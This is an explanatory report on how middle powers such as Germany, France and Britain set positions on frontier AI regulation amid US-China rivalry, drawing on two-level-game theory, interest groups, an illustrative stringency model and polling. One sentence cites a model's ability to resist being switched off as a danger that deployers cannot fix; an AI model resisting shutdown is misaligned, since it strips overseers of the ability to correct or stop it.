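# How middle powers form positions on frontier AI regulation under great-power rivalry

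## What middle powers and frontier AI rules are

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI models. Every other government has to decide what rules, if any, to set for models that foreign firms built under foreign law. Germany, France and the United Kingdom deal with the same developers and the same two great powers but have taken different positions. Germany and France fall under the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that imposes binding duties on developers of powerful models. The United Kingdom has no such law and relies on voluntary testing.

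The two EU members do not always act together either. The first signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a September text calling for mandatory testing before release, include the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, but no French or British leader. Seven weeks later France launched its own declaration, and the first list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes France but not Germany or Britain.

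Dependence on foreign AI models may help explain the positions middle powers take. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries run on these models has something to lose if it offends the supplier or the supplier's government. The risk is real. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a US export-control directive of June 2026 led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. But Germany, France and Britain all buy from the same few suppliers, so dependence alone cannot explain why their positions differ. Either it affects them unequally, or domestic factors also shape their positions.

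### Two senses of "middle power"

In international relations, a middle power is a state with more influence than a small power and less than a great power. Canada and Australia are the usual examples, and scholars often describe such states as preferring multilateral institutions and tending to mediate between larger countries. There is no agreed test for which countries qualify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria in use: material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, and how a country's own diplomats describe it. These criteria can give different results for the same country. France and Britain, for example, have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and many writers would still call them great powers on those grounds.

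Writers on AI use "middle power" more narrowly, though few would dispute that France and Britain fit their definition. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht described AI middle powers as advanced economies with some way to gain a niche or leverage in a world of great AI powers. He used the G20 without the United States and China as shorthand for the group.

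Schwab and colleagues object that defining middle powers by economic advancement leaves out countries whose rules matter. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They therefore look at a country's place in the AI economy instead of its wealth. Together, the two accounts give a workable definition of a middle power as an advanced or regionally influential state or bloc outside the United States and China that hosts no developer at the capability frontier but matters as a market or rule-maker. The EU counts as one, and so do its larger members.

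### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The AI Act uses "general-purpose" for models that developers train on large amounts of data, that can competently perform many distinct tasks, and that other firms can build into their own products. A model that led the field three years ago is still general-purpose but is no longer a frontier model.

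Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators have reached for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb for large language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

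That hypothetical model would be just over the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. It would have about an eighth of the compute at which Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 California law, defines a model as "frontier", which is 10^26 operations. The AI Act classes a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other indicators. The act presumes that a model above its threshold has these capabilities. SB 53 instead makes its threshold part of the definition of a frontier model.

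Compute is a practical basis for rules because a developer can count it and can estimate it before training begins, but it is a rough measure of capability. Better algorithms and data get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a new model below a threshold may outperform an old one above it. The frontier also moves every few months, while a statutory threshold stays fixed until someone amends it, so a model can be well above 10^25 operations and still be far less capable than the best available.

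### France, Canada and Britain as boundary cases

Schwab and colleagues class France and Canada as middle powers, although France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models. They count a country as hosting a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there has trained a model at or above California's threshold. Their test uses published third-party estimates as of 30 July 2026, and neither Mistral nor Cohere meets it.

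The classification depends partly on where the line is drawn. The EU would presume that a French model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but France would still be a middle power.

The two governments rate themselves more highly. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reports that in September 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, alongside President Emmanuel Macron, placed Canada and France with the United States and China at the forefront of AI development. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Carney later announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere. Brookings is more sceptical about Mistral, pointing to its growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a funder and customer. The compute estimates support that scepticism. The ambition still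 matters, because a government with a national developer has that company's interests to consider when it writes rules for other countries' developers.

Britain is an awkward case because Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. A literal headquarters test would make Britain the host of a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues still include Britain in their sample, and the best reason for doing so is that Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company, owns Google DeepMind and controls the money and computing power behind its models. But Google DeepMind's head office and many of its researchers are within reach of British law. This gives Britain potential leverage that Germany lacks, though it is unclear whether any British government would use it.

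### Duties on developers and duties on deployers

AI rules can apply to developers, who train and release models, and to deployers, who use them. A deployer might be a bank that screens loan applications with a model or a hospital that uses one to summarise patient notes. A law might require developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release, give independent evaluators access and report serious incidents. It might require deployers to have a person check important decisions or to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine.

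Duties on deployers cannot easily replace duties on developers. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product that other firms build on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, although the images may appear wherever the model is available. A rule for deployers can punish that use, but it does not change what the model can generate.

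Geography also matters here for a middle power, because most of the deployers are at home and the leading developers are abroad. In later work that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Leicht concludes that such countries should concentrate on deployment. He argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. His advice suits harms that arise from a particular use. It is less useful when the danger lies in the model itself, such as an ability to help with weapons or to resist being switched off, because the developer has already made the important choices before a deployer receives the model.

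### The forms a position can take

A government's position is what it commits itself to. Commitments can take several forms, and the burdens they place on the government and the developer differ considerably.

- A binding law puts duties on developers or deployers and backs them with penalties. The AI Act is the leading example.
- A vote in the Council of the EU commits a member state for or against a draft law. A government can lose the vote and still have to live with the law.
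- A code of practice spells out how a developer can meet a legal duty. The EU has one for general-purpose AI. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that stay out still have to satisfy the law by some other route.
- Voluntary testing gives a public body access to models with the developer's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that dates from 2023, works this way.
- A declaration records what leaders say they want. Neither of the autumn 2026 texts is binding.
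- A refusal to sign is a position too, particularly when the government gives its reasons.

A rule's form indicates little about how demanding its content is. Merz signed a text in favour of mandatory testing, but his signature does not oblige any company to submit to a test. Britain tests models before release, also without obliging companies to take part. According to Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*, the office of the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September 2026 that officials expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models. Developers are not legally required to meet that expectation.

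Voluntary access may also discourage a government from diverging from US policy. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said that Britain's special access to American models was partly why its government would want to stay aligned with Washington, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Jones was urging Burnham to sign the Finnish-led call, so he was not making excuses for the government. But he was giving his own interpretation of the government's motives, not an admission on its behalf.

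Refusals to sign international statements need careful interpretation. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. France and Germany were among the 61 countries that signed, according to *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, on the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz. Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not go far enough into the harder questions of national security. The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that Downing Street denied the American refusal had anything to do with its decision. Britain's refusal was explicit, but the denial is weak evidence about its motive, because a government would probably issue such a denial whether or not it was true.

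A country's absence from a list of signatories is weaker evidence of its position than a signature. Burnham took part in the November 2026 call that Macron chaired, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), but Britain was not on the first list of signatories published that day. The list remained open to further signatories. Early accounts of it also differ. Global News named Japan among the initial endorsers, but Japan was not on the Canadian government's list.

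### Who makes the law

EU member states make AI law jointly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a draft. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, can each amend it, and it becomes law only when both approve the same text. For a measure like the AI Act to pass the Council, at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population must support it, while at least four states with more than 35% can block it. Germany and France have about a third of the population between them, so even together they need allies to pass or block a law. The act applies in every member state, including any that voted against it, and the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

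None of this applies to declarations, which leaders sign for themselves. So the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, could join Merz on the September list without Macron.

Britain left the EU in 2020 and now makes its own laws. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass a frontier AI law on its own timetable or decide not to have one. Such a law would cover one national market rather than the EU's 27.

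### Timeline, November 2023 to November 2026

- November 2023: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain
- May 2024: AI summit in Seoul, with voluntary safety commitments by developers
- August 2024: EU AI Act enters into force
- February 2025: AI Action Summit in Paris
- July 2025: EU code of practice for general-purpose AI
- August 2025: the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply
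- September 2025: California enacts SB 53
- February 2026: AI summit in New Delhi
- June 2026: US export-control directive on two Anthropic models; the EU joins Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative
- 21 September 2026: Call for Control of Frontier AI Models
- 23 September 2026: UN Security Council meeting on AI
- 9 November 2026: Paris Call for AI safety and security
- 30 November 2026: Burnham's appeal for international agreement on human control of AI, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)

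## How a government bargains at home and abroad at once

A government that wants rules for foreign AI models can meet resistance both at home and abroad. At home, companies, voters, coalition partners and other ministries can block the rules. Abroad, the governments and firms that supply the models can punish the country for adopting them. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of bargaining a "two-level game" in his much-cited article *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A leader negotiates with other governments at one table and with domestic groups at another, and a sensible move at one table may be disastrous at the other.

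Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan pledged to aim for 7% growth. Putnam found that a strong minority inside each government already wanted its country's apparent concession but could not get it through alone. In West Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry favoured a stimulus, while the Finance Ministry and the central bank opposed it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant and let the summit push him into a policy he privately favoured.

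On this reading, the deal needed both foreign pressure and domestic support. Putnam admits it is hard to prove what the governments would have done without the summit. One summit is also too little evidence to establish how often bargaining works this way. Putnam calls the two-level game a metaphor, not yet a theory.

### The acceptable range

Putnam divides a negotiation into two steps. Leaders first reach a tentative agreement, and each then needs approval at home, which may mean a parliamentary vote or the cooperation of a ministry, a trade union or an industry. These domestic groups compare the deal with having no agreement at all, because they cannot change it without reopening the talks. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a government's "win-set", and two governments can agree only on a deal that falls within both their win-sets.

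Suppose two governments are negotiating a common testing standard for AI models, with strictness on a scale from 0 to 10. The first could get anything from 4 to 9 approved at home and the second anything from 1 to 6, so they can settle anywhere from 4 to 6. If the first government's parliament then rules out anything below 5, the second has to accept 5 or 6 or go without a deal. The narrower range strengthens the first government's bargaining position, but if its parliament insists on at least 7, there is no overlap and the talks fail.

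This gives negotiators a reason to exaggerate how little they can accept. Their claims are most convincing when the other side can see the limit. In the Panama Canal talks, American negotiators told the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Similarly, a European Commission official under pressure over the AI Act can point out that only the Council and the European Parliament can change it, although the official still has some choice about how strictly to enforce it. A British minister in charge of a voluntary testing scheme cannot cite a comparable limit.

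The range of acceptable deals also depends on how much a country would lose without one. Putnam expects more general support for international agreements in smaller, more dependent economies. If that is right, supply concentration (a few firms or governments controlling frontier models and the computing power behind them) should make a middle power more willing to agree and easier to pressure.

Internal division can also widen the range of deals a government can get approved at home, which may make a divided country easier to reach agreement with than a united one. Suppose 45% of the people whose consent matters want standard A and would prefer no deal to standard B, 45% hold the opposite view, and 10% would accept either. Either standard would pass with 55%. If instead 90% wanted A and would reject B, only A would pass.

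### How a foreign government reaches domestic groups

A foreign government can try to change the acceptable range by offering benefits to domestic groups or threatening them with losses. Putnam argues that it should concentrate on the groups that could change sides. Trade retaliation, for example, is most effective when it hits uncommitted groups, because committed free-traders and protectionists will not change their positions. AI developers already tend to want light rules, so a foreign government gains little by winning them over. The banks and manufacturers that use the models look like a better target, because they want reliable products but have much to lose if access ends.

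An international deal can also offer something that domestic politics cannot. At Bonn, the prospect of faster growth abroad could win over people who cared more about export jobs than about the policy itself. A middle power might likewise soften an AI rule in return for chips or investment in data centres. The deal can gain support without changing anyone's mind about AI safety if enough people value the chips or investment more than the stricter rule.

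Foreign pressure may also change domestic opinion. It can encourage a minority, or it can anger people who would otherwise have stayed neutral. Putnam thinks a backlash is more likely when people regard the foreign government as an adversary. He also thinks backlash is the less common result, because governments avoid public pressure that they expect to backfire. The results of the threats governments do make are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if they made threats more freely.

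### Rival accounts of where positions come from

The two-level game does not explain what domestic groups want or which of them matter most. A theory of domestic politics has to explain that, and the main candidates lead to different predictions about frontier AI rules.

*Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (Moravcsik, 2018) starts with the groups that gain or lose from a policy. Governments want to stay in office, so they take up the aims of groups that can help or hurt them. Producers often have the most at stake, but their demands compete with limits on public spending, the case for regulation and other public concerns. Governments then bargain with each other, and those with the best alternatives to a deal get the best terms.

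He uses this to explain why France backed a common European farm policy in the early 1960s. Farmers wanted income support, but the French government could not afford ever larger subsidies for surplus crops. President Charles de Gaulle accepted supranational institutions that he disliked to get French produce into a protected German market.

Moravcsik's account implies that frontier AI rules will follow the balance between developers, business users and people worried about safety. A government with a promising national developer should regulate developers less strictly than one without, and its rules should change as these groups' interests change. It would count against the account if two countries with similar industries, publics and alternatives kept very different rules, or if a country had a strict law that most of the affected groups opposed.

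Moravcsik's 1997 article *Taking Preferences Seriously* separates a state's preferences, the outcomes it wants before anyone threatens it, from the strategies it adopts in response to other states. The distinction is useful, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because a retreat under foreign pressure can always be explained as a change of strategy. A fair test needs evidence of what the government wanted before the threat. Moravcsik reports that his approach explained five major steps in European integration up to 1992 better than its rivals did. He was judging his own theory, though he also concedes that economic interests alone might have produced only a free trade area with some common regulation.

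Realists start with power relations between states. Putnam quotes an extreme version from a 1984 paper by David Lake, which held that a state's interests follow from the international system "at all times and under all circumstances". On that view, a middle power's rules should reflect its access dependence, meaning what it would lose if a foreign government or firm withheld models or computing power. More dependent countries should have weaker rules, equally dependent ones should have similar rules, and a government facing a credible threat should retreat whichever party is in office. If a highly dependent government kept or tightened its rules after such a threat, that would be strong evidence against the realist account.

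The contrast between Britain and Germany is already hard to explain by dependence, though a realist could reasonably reply that the size of the EU market protects Germany. The definition of dependence would then have to include what a country can do to its supplier as well as what the supplier can do to it.

In a looser version, outside power sets the problem but leaves a choice of response. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies South Korea, Singapore and India and argues that capable middle powers can delay commitments, side with a great power on only some issues, or act as go-betweens on standards. An early commitment could tie them to the wrong technology or partner. This is plausible, but it can explain too much. If weak rules count as deference, vague rules as hedging and strict rules as a bid for autonomy, no rule could prove the theory wrong. A more testable claim is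 that a hedging government should commit once it becomes clear which supplier or standard will win. If its rules stayed vague long after that, hedging would not explain why.

Another explanation is that institutions and ideas shape a government's position. Officials tend to extend the laws and regulators they already have. They may also believe in digital sovereignty, meaning that a country or bloc should control the digital systems it relies on. If institutions and ideas matter most, new AI rules should resemble older rules in the same country, and a government attached to sovereignty should accept real economic costs to keep control. Evidence against this view would include governments dropping their usual approach as soon as it became expensive, or talking about sovereignty while spending and enforcing very little.

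Governments that want digital sovereignty can still disagree about how strict AI regulation should be. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that small and middle powers can realistically control how models are run, deployed and governed, but that very few can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A government that concentrates on governance may want strict duties for developers, while one that still hopes to build a frontier model may want to exempt its own developers from them.

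Moravcsik also doubts that ideas change policy much unless they are tied to a concrete problem. He argues that diffuse demands about identity tend to get symbolic responses. He notes that in Ireland's first referendum on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, 80% of "no" voters either could give no reason or gave a decisive reason that was factually baseless or unrelated to Europe, and that a second vote reversed the result. This evidence about voters in one referendum is less informative about officials, whose habits and beliefs may be more stable.

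Schwab and colleagues' mapping of twenty jurisdictions offers some evidence on these accounts. Four in five of the public bodies they identified had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and some countries send reports of AI incidents through channels built for cyber attacks or financial crime. This fits the institutional account well. They also found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, but this is consistent with almost any account, since governments may fear the United States, listen to industry or rely on regulators with few powers.

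South Korea is a more informative case. According to Schwab and colleagues, it is the only jurisdiction in their sample to have legislated binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI on its own initiative. Under the simplest realist account, this is unexpected because South Korea depends on the United States for its defence. It is still only one case, and its significance depends largely on how firmly the government enforces the law.

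### An illustrative model of stringency

A small model with invented numbers makes it easier to see how domestic demands and foreign threats combine. Let *s* be stringency, or how demanding a rule is for a developer, from 0 for no duty to 10 for the strictest binding regime. Developers want 2, industrial users want 4 and the public wants 8. Their political weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The government chooses *s* to minimise the weighted squared distance from what the groups want:

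L(s) = 0.3(s − 2)² + 0.3(s − 4)² + 0.4(s − 8)².

Because the distances are squared, the government tries hard to avoid leaving any important group far from its goal. Its best choice is the weighted average, 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.

Now suppose that a foreign government may punish any rule stricter than 3. The expected penalty is *p* for each unit above that level. A 20% chance of losing 10 per unit, for example, gives *p* = 2. The government now minimises

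L(s) + p × max(0, s − 3).

The slope of L is 2(s − 5), so above 3 the best choice is where 2(s − 5) + p = 0, or s = 5 − p/2. With a penalty of 2 per unit, the optimum falls from 5 to 4, and with a penalty of 4 per unit it falls to 3. A larger threatened penalty would not lower it further, because a rule at 3 already avoids the penalty.

But the threat might anger voters. Suppose the weights become 0.2 for developers, 0.2 for users and 0.6 for the public. The domestic optimum is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.

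| Expected penalty per unit above 3 | Best *s* with the original weights | Best *s* after a backlash |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |

With a backlash and a penalty of 2, the government chooses 5, as it would have without the threat. A bigger threat can still work, but it has to outweigh the anger it causes.

The rival accounts emphasize different parts of the model. Realists care most about *p*. Moravcsik would look first at the groups' goals and weights, which he treats as settled before the foreign threat arrives. An institutional account would add a penalty for moving away from existing law. In the backlash column, foreign pressure changes the domestic weights, which is a problem for any attempt to work out domestic preferences first and add the pressure afterwards. Putnam makes the same objection to modelling the two levels separately.

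Only the part of the risk of losing access that rises with stringency belongs in *p*. If a country faces the same risk whatever rules it adopts, that risk adds the same expected loss at every value of *s* and does not change the optimum. The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models shows that the United States can impose a sudden loss on its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the company could not quickly separate foreign from American users, and that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. But the stated concern was cyber security, and the directive did not punish any country for its AI rules. Estimating *p* therefore requires estimating how much the risk rises with stringency, as well as the harm from losing access.

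The result also changes if the supplier cuts off access completely once a rule passes 3, instead of increasing the penalty with each unit. With the original weights, moving from 5 to 3 raises the government's domestic loss by (5 − 3)² = 4. The government would move to 3 if the expected loss from the cut-off were more than 4, and otherwise stay at 5. It would no longer compromise at 4, because that would bring the full penalty without giving it the rule it wants.

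The result also depends on how domestic groups reach a decision. Under weighted majority voting, the industrial users would have the deciding vote and the rule would be 4. After the backlash, the public would hold 60% of the votes and could set the rule at 8. A foreign government that misjudged how the groups decide could therefore badly misjudge the effect of its threat.

### Risk, ministries and positions for show

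The model treats the public's goal as a known number, but nobody knows exactly how dangerous the next frontier AI system will be. Suppose the public would want 10 if the system turned out to be dangerous and 4 if it did not, and thinks danger is twice as likely as safety. The average is still 8, so the model gives the same answer as before. Real governments may instead wait for more evidence, as Tran's account of delay would suggest, or lean towards strict rules because a disaster would be much worse than unnecessary paperwork. The model leaves out that difference in harm because it uses squared distance, which makes a rule that is too weak by 2 exactly as bad as one that is too strict by 2.

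The model also assumes that one person chooses for the whole government. At Bonn, German ministries wanted opposite things, and Putnam argues that "the state" should be a plural noun. An economics ministry may give industrial users far more weight than an interior ministry does. The result can depend on which ministry writes the draft and which one the head of government supports, even if public opinion has not changed.

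Finally, a government may announce a policy it does not intend to carry out. Putnam suggests that leaders can gain at home just by appearing at a summit, and that Western summits had come to put publicity ahead of substance. A government could sign a declaration that calls for a stringency of 8 while it enforces rules closer to 4. The signature might satisfy voters with little harm to the government, provided voters do not look closely at the rules and the foreign supplier does not take the declaration literally.

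## What domestic groups want from frontier AI rules

A government writing frontier AI rules hears demands from developers, business users, investors, artists, campaigners, the public and its own security services. Some of these demands are more about copyright or electricity than the danger of a model. Each group's usual interests are below, although individual organisations often depart from them.

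| Group | What it stands to gain or lose | Rule it usually favours | Main channel of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-grown developers | Compliance costs, funding, a chance to catch up | Light duties and high thresholds | Access to ministers as a national champion |
| Industrial and financial users | Reliable access, trade secrets, liability for faults | Duties on the developer, few on the user | Trade associations |
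| Cloud and data-centre investors | Power, land, steady demand | Quick permits and predictable rules | Promises of investment |
| Creative industries | Licence fees, control over their work | Disclosure of training data, payment for use | Courts, parliaments, well-known artists |
| Safety and rights groups | Their cause, and their supporters' trust | Mandatory testing or bans, limits on police and welfare uses | Draft bills, polls, protests |
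| Security services | Early knowledge of dangerous capabilities | State access before release, exemptions for their own systems | Confidential advice |
| General public | Jobs, safety, useful services | Independent oversight | Elections |

### Developers and the firms that build on their models

Much of the cost of complying with a frontier AI rule is fixed. A developer needs roughly the same safety staff, documents and outside evaluators whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these cost €5 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 5% of annual revenue at a company with €100 million in sales, but 0.05% at one with €10 billion.

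A compute threshold imposes all of its extra duties at once. Under the AI Act, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk and has to meet those duties, while one trained with 9 × 10^24 operations falls below the presumption. Developers therefore have a strong reason to ask for a higher threshold if they are close to it, but little reason if they are far above it.

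The French developer Mistral lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models in 2023, as did Aleph Alpha in Germany. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that in September 2026 Mistral rejected calls for a pause and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. The accusation serves Mistral's commercial interests, but it is not absurd, because fixed costs weigh less on the largest firms. A pause that bound only the leaders would give Mistral time to catch up, so its opposition may mean that it expects such rules to cover smaller developers too.

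A bank or manufacturer that builds on someone else's model may be liable when its product goes wrong, even though it cannot inspect the training data or remove a dangerous capability. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model and each would have to spend €50,000 testing it. Together they would spend €50 million on work the developer could do once for, say, €5 million. Even if the developer passed on the whole cost, each firm would pay only €5,000.

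Duties on AI developers are attractive to users unless they lead a developer to delay or withhold its model. A firm with no good substitute may then prefer a weaker rule to losing access. When few developers supply the models, domestic demand for regulation can therefore fall before any foreign government makes a threat.

Finance already has some rules for upstream suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has allowed supervisors to directly oversee critical technology suppliers to banks and insurers. The act is evidence of what legislators wanted, but banks may have wanted something different.

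Industrial companies have not consistently asked for duties on developers. In 2020, the French aerospace and defence company Thales complained that a European Commission consultation on AI emphasised concerns more than opportunities. When the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023, about 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter calling for lighter rules. Large industrial companies often develop AI systems as well as buying them, which may explain why they do not behave like companies that only buy AI.

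British business opinion is also mixed. Barclays found that 62% of executives considered Britain a more attractive base than Europe, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, from September 2025. But Erin Young of the Institute of Directors argued that good governance gives companies strategic direction rather than holding them back. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* quotes her remark, though it was written by a parliamentarian with his own AI bill, who had an incentive to cite business support.

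Users also have to decide how much to depend on one supplier. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) criticizes the idea that American firms should supply the models while Europe supplies factories and industrial expertise. She argues that a model built deeply into a manufacturer would take in its trade secrets, prices and contracts, and that the manufacturer would soon have no realistic way to leave. She cites European companies that built businesses on American search engines and app stores, only for the terms to become less favorable to them.

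Caffarra also points out that open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, have narrowed the gap with the leading American models. This weakens her warning a little. A factory that has not rebuilt its systems around a single supplier keeps some bargaining power if a cheaper model is good enough. Firms that expect to switch suppliers easily risk less by supporting stricter rules.

### Investors, creative industries, campaigners and security services

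Data-centre investors care more about electricity and permits than about model testing. Caffarra describes a proposal for European governments to help the largest cloud companies with energy and planning in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. She opposes it, but it shows how an investor can tie a local building project to a country's access to those models.

AI investments are large enough to get a president's attention. Around the February 2025 summit in Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, most of it private. An investor can threaten to build a data centre in a neighbouring country instead. This threat makes more sense against a planning rule than against a testing duty on a developer in California, because a data centre in France can serve customers whether or not the model's developer has to file a safety report.

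Creative industries want AI developers to pay for the work they use in training, or at least to disclose enough for rights holders to ask for payment. They can also press their claims in court, an option that safety campaigners mostly lack. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, in a copyright case against OpenAI over song lyrics. In Britain, the House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 to make AI companies disclose their use of copyrighted works, but the government got its data bill passed without that requirement.

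Artists and safety campaigners can both support transparency, but they need different information. A list of the songs in a training set does little to show whether a model can carry out a cyber attack. A government could satisfy musicians with a licensing scheme and still have no frontier safety rules.

Campaigners disagree about priorities too. Rights groups concentrate on how public bodies use AI. The Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants, a Brussels NGO, used the Commission's 2020 consultation to raise concerns about policing and immigration control. Safety groups worry more about what the models can do. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has commissioned polls and drafted legislation in Britain. PauseAI activists protested outside the European Parliament in September 2026, according to Clubic.

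Security services leave little public evidence of what they ask for. They have an interest in learning about dangerous capabilities early and in keeping their own systems exempt from the rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Security officials who want early access may not support binding law. If developers provide it voluntarily, officials may worry that a legal duty would make the companies less cooperative. That would fit Darren Jones's explanation of Britain's alignment with Washington.

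### What organisations told the European Commission

The Commission's consultation, which ran from February to June 2020, allows a more systematic comparison. It drew 1,216 replies, 505 of them from identifiable organisations based in the EU. Businesses and business associations sent about 40% of the 505, and roughly a quarter of those businesses worked in technology.

Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the importance of six concerns about AI, such as safety and discrimination. They used the same scale for six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. Regression estimates of the average score for each type of organisation are:

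| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted lighter rules than everyone else, but their answers were still much closer to "very important" than to "not important at all". Technology companies scored 4.06 on mandatory requirements and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. These similar scores don't rule out a split between developers and users, because the questions did not ask who should carry each duty. A developer and a bank could both support mandatory testing while each expected the other to pay for it.

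The gap between businesses and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The estimated business score for mandatory requirements fell from about 4.4 at the bottom of an index of commercial AI strength to 4.1 at the top. This fits Moravcsik's emphasis on producers, although a 0.3-point drop is modest on a five-point scale.

The consultation also took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when few companies were thinking about duties for general-purpose models. Organisations chose whether to reply, and a company that publicly gave a requirement a score of 5 could still lobby against the details later. The results are better evidence of how groups differed than of how strict a frontier AI rule any of them would accept now.

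### Public opinion in Britain, France and Germany

Voters in all three countries tend to support regulation. English, Posthofen and colleagues at the polling company YouGov surveyed almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, mostly in September and December 2025. They asked people to choose between effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", and letting companies develop new technology freely under lighter rules. They also asked whether governments should enforce rules on Big Tech at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or soften their approach to improve relations with him. YouGov presented the study as its own research.

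On 13–15 September 2026, the British research company Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for the news organisation Politico, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). People could choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks, on the grounds that AI was already good enough, and continuing it for "significant benefits". Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* gives the British and German results, and Clubic gives the French one.

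| Position | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effective regulation, even if AI develops more slowly (2025) | 78% | a majority | 59% |
| Enforce Big Tech rules, even at the risk of annoying Trump (2025) | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Pause development of more advanced AI (September 2026) | 51% | 48% | 45% |

Britain has the highest support for regulation and for a pause but no frontier AI law. Germany has the lowest support for both, but the AI Act applies there and its chancellor signed a call for mandatory testing. Public opinion alone therefore cannot explain why the two countries' policies differ. The Act may also lower German support, because Germans who think the EU already regulates AI have less reason to want more regulation.

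The question about Trump is the most relevant to foreign pressure. Only 9% of Britons, 17% of the French and 11% of Germans wanted a softer approach. But annoying a president is a vague consequence, and the answers might change if respondents were told that local hospitals could lose their AI tools. English and colleagues also attribute part of the result to Trump's unpopularity. Voters' support for rules on social media companies may also not fully extend to frontier models.

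The French are almost evenly split when asked about falling behind other countries on AI. Clubic reports that 42.6% would accept France lagging in return for safer and more responsible AI, while 40.2% would rather take risks to keep up. About 53% of Britons would accept falling behind. Half of French men put keeping up first, compared with 31% of French women. Support for a pause varied less by party, from 56% among voters for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire to 51% for Macron's Ensemble and 48% for the far-right Rassemblement national. A French government would risk upsetting part of its electorate with either choice, but the division does not follow the usual party lines.

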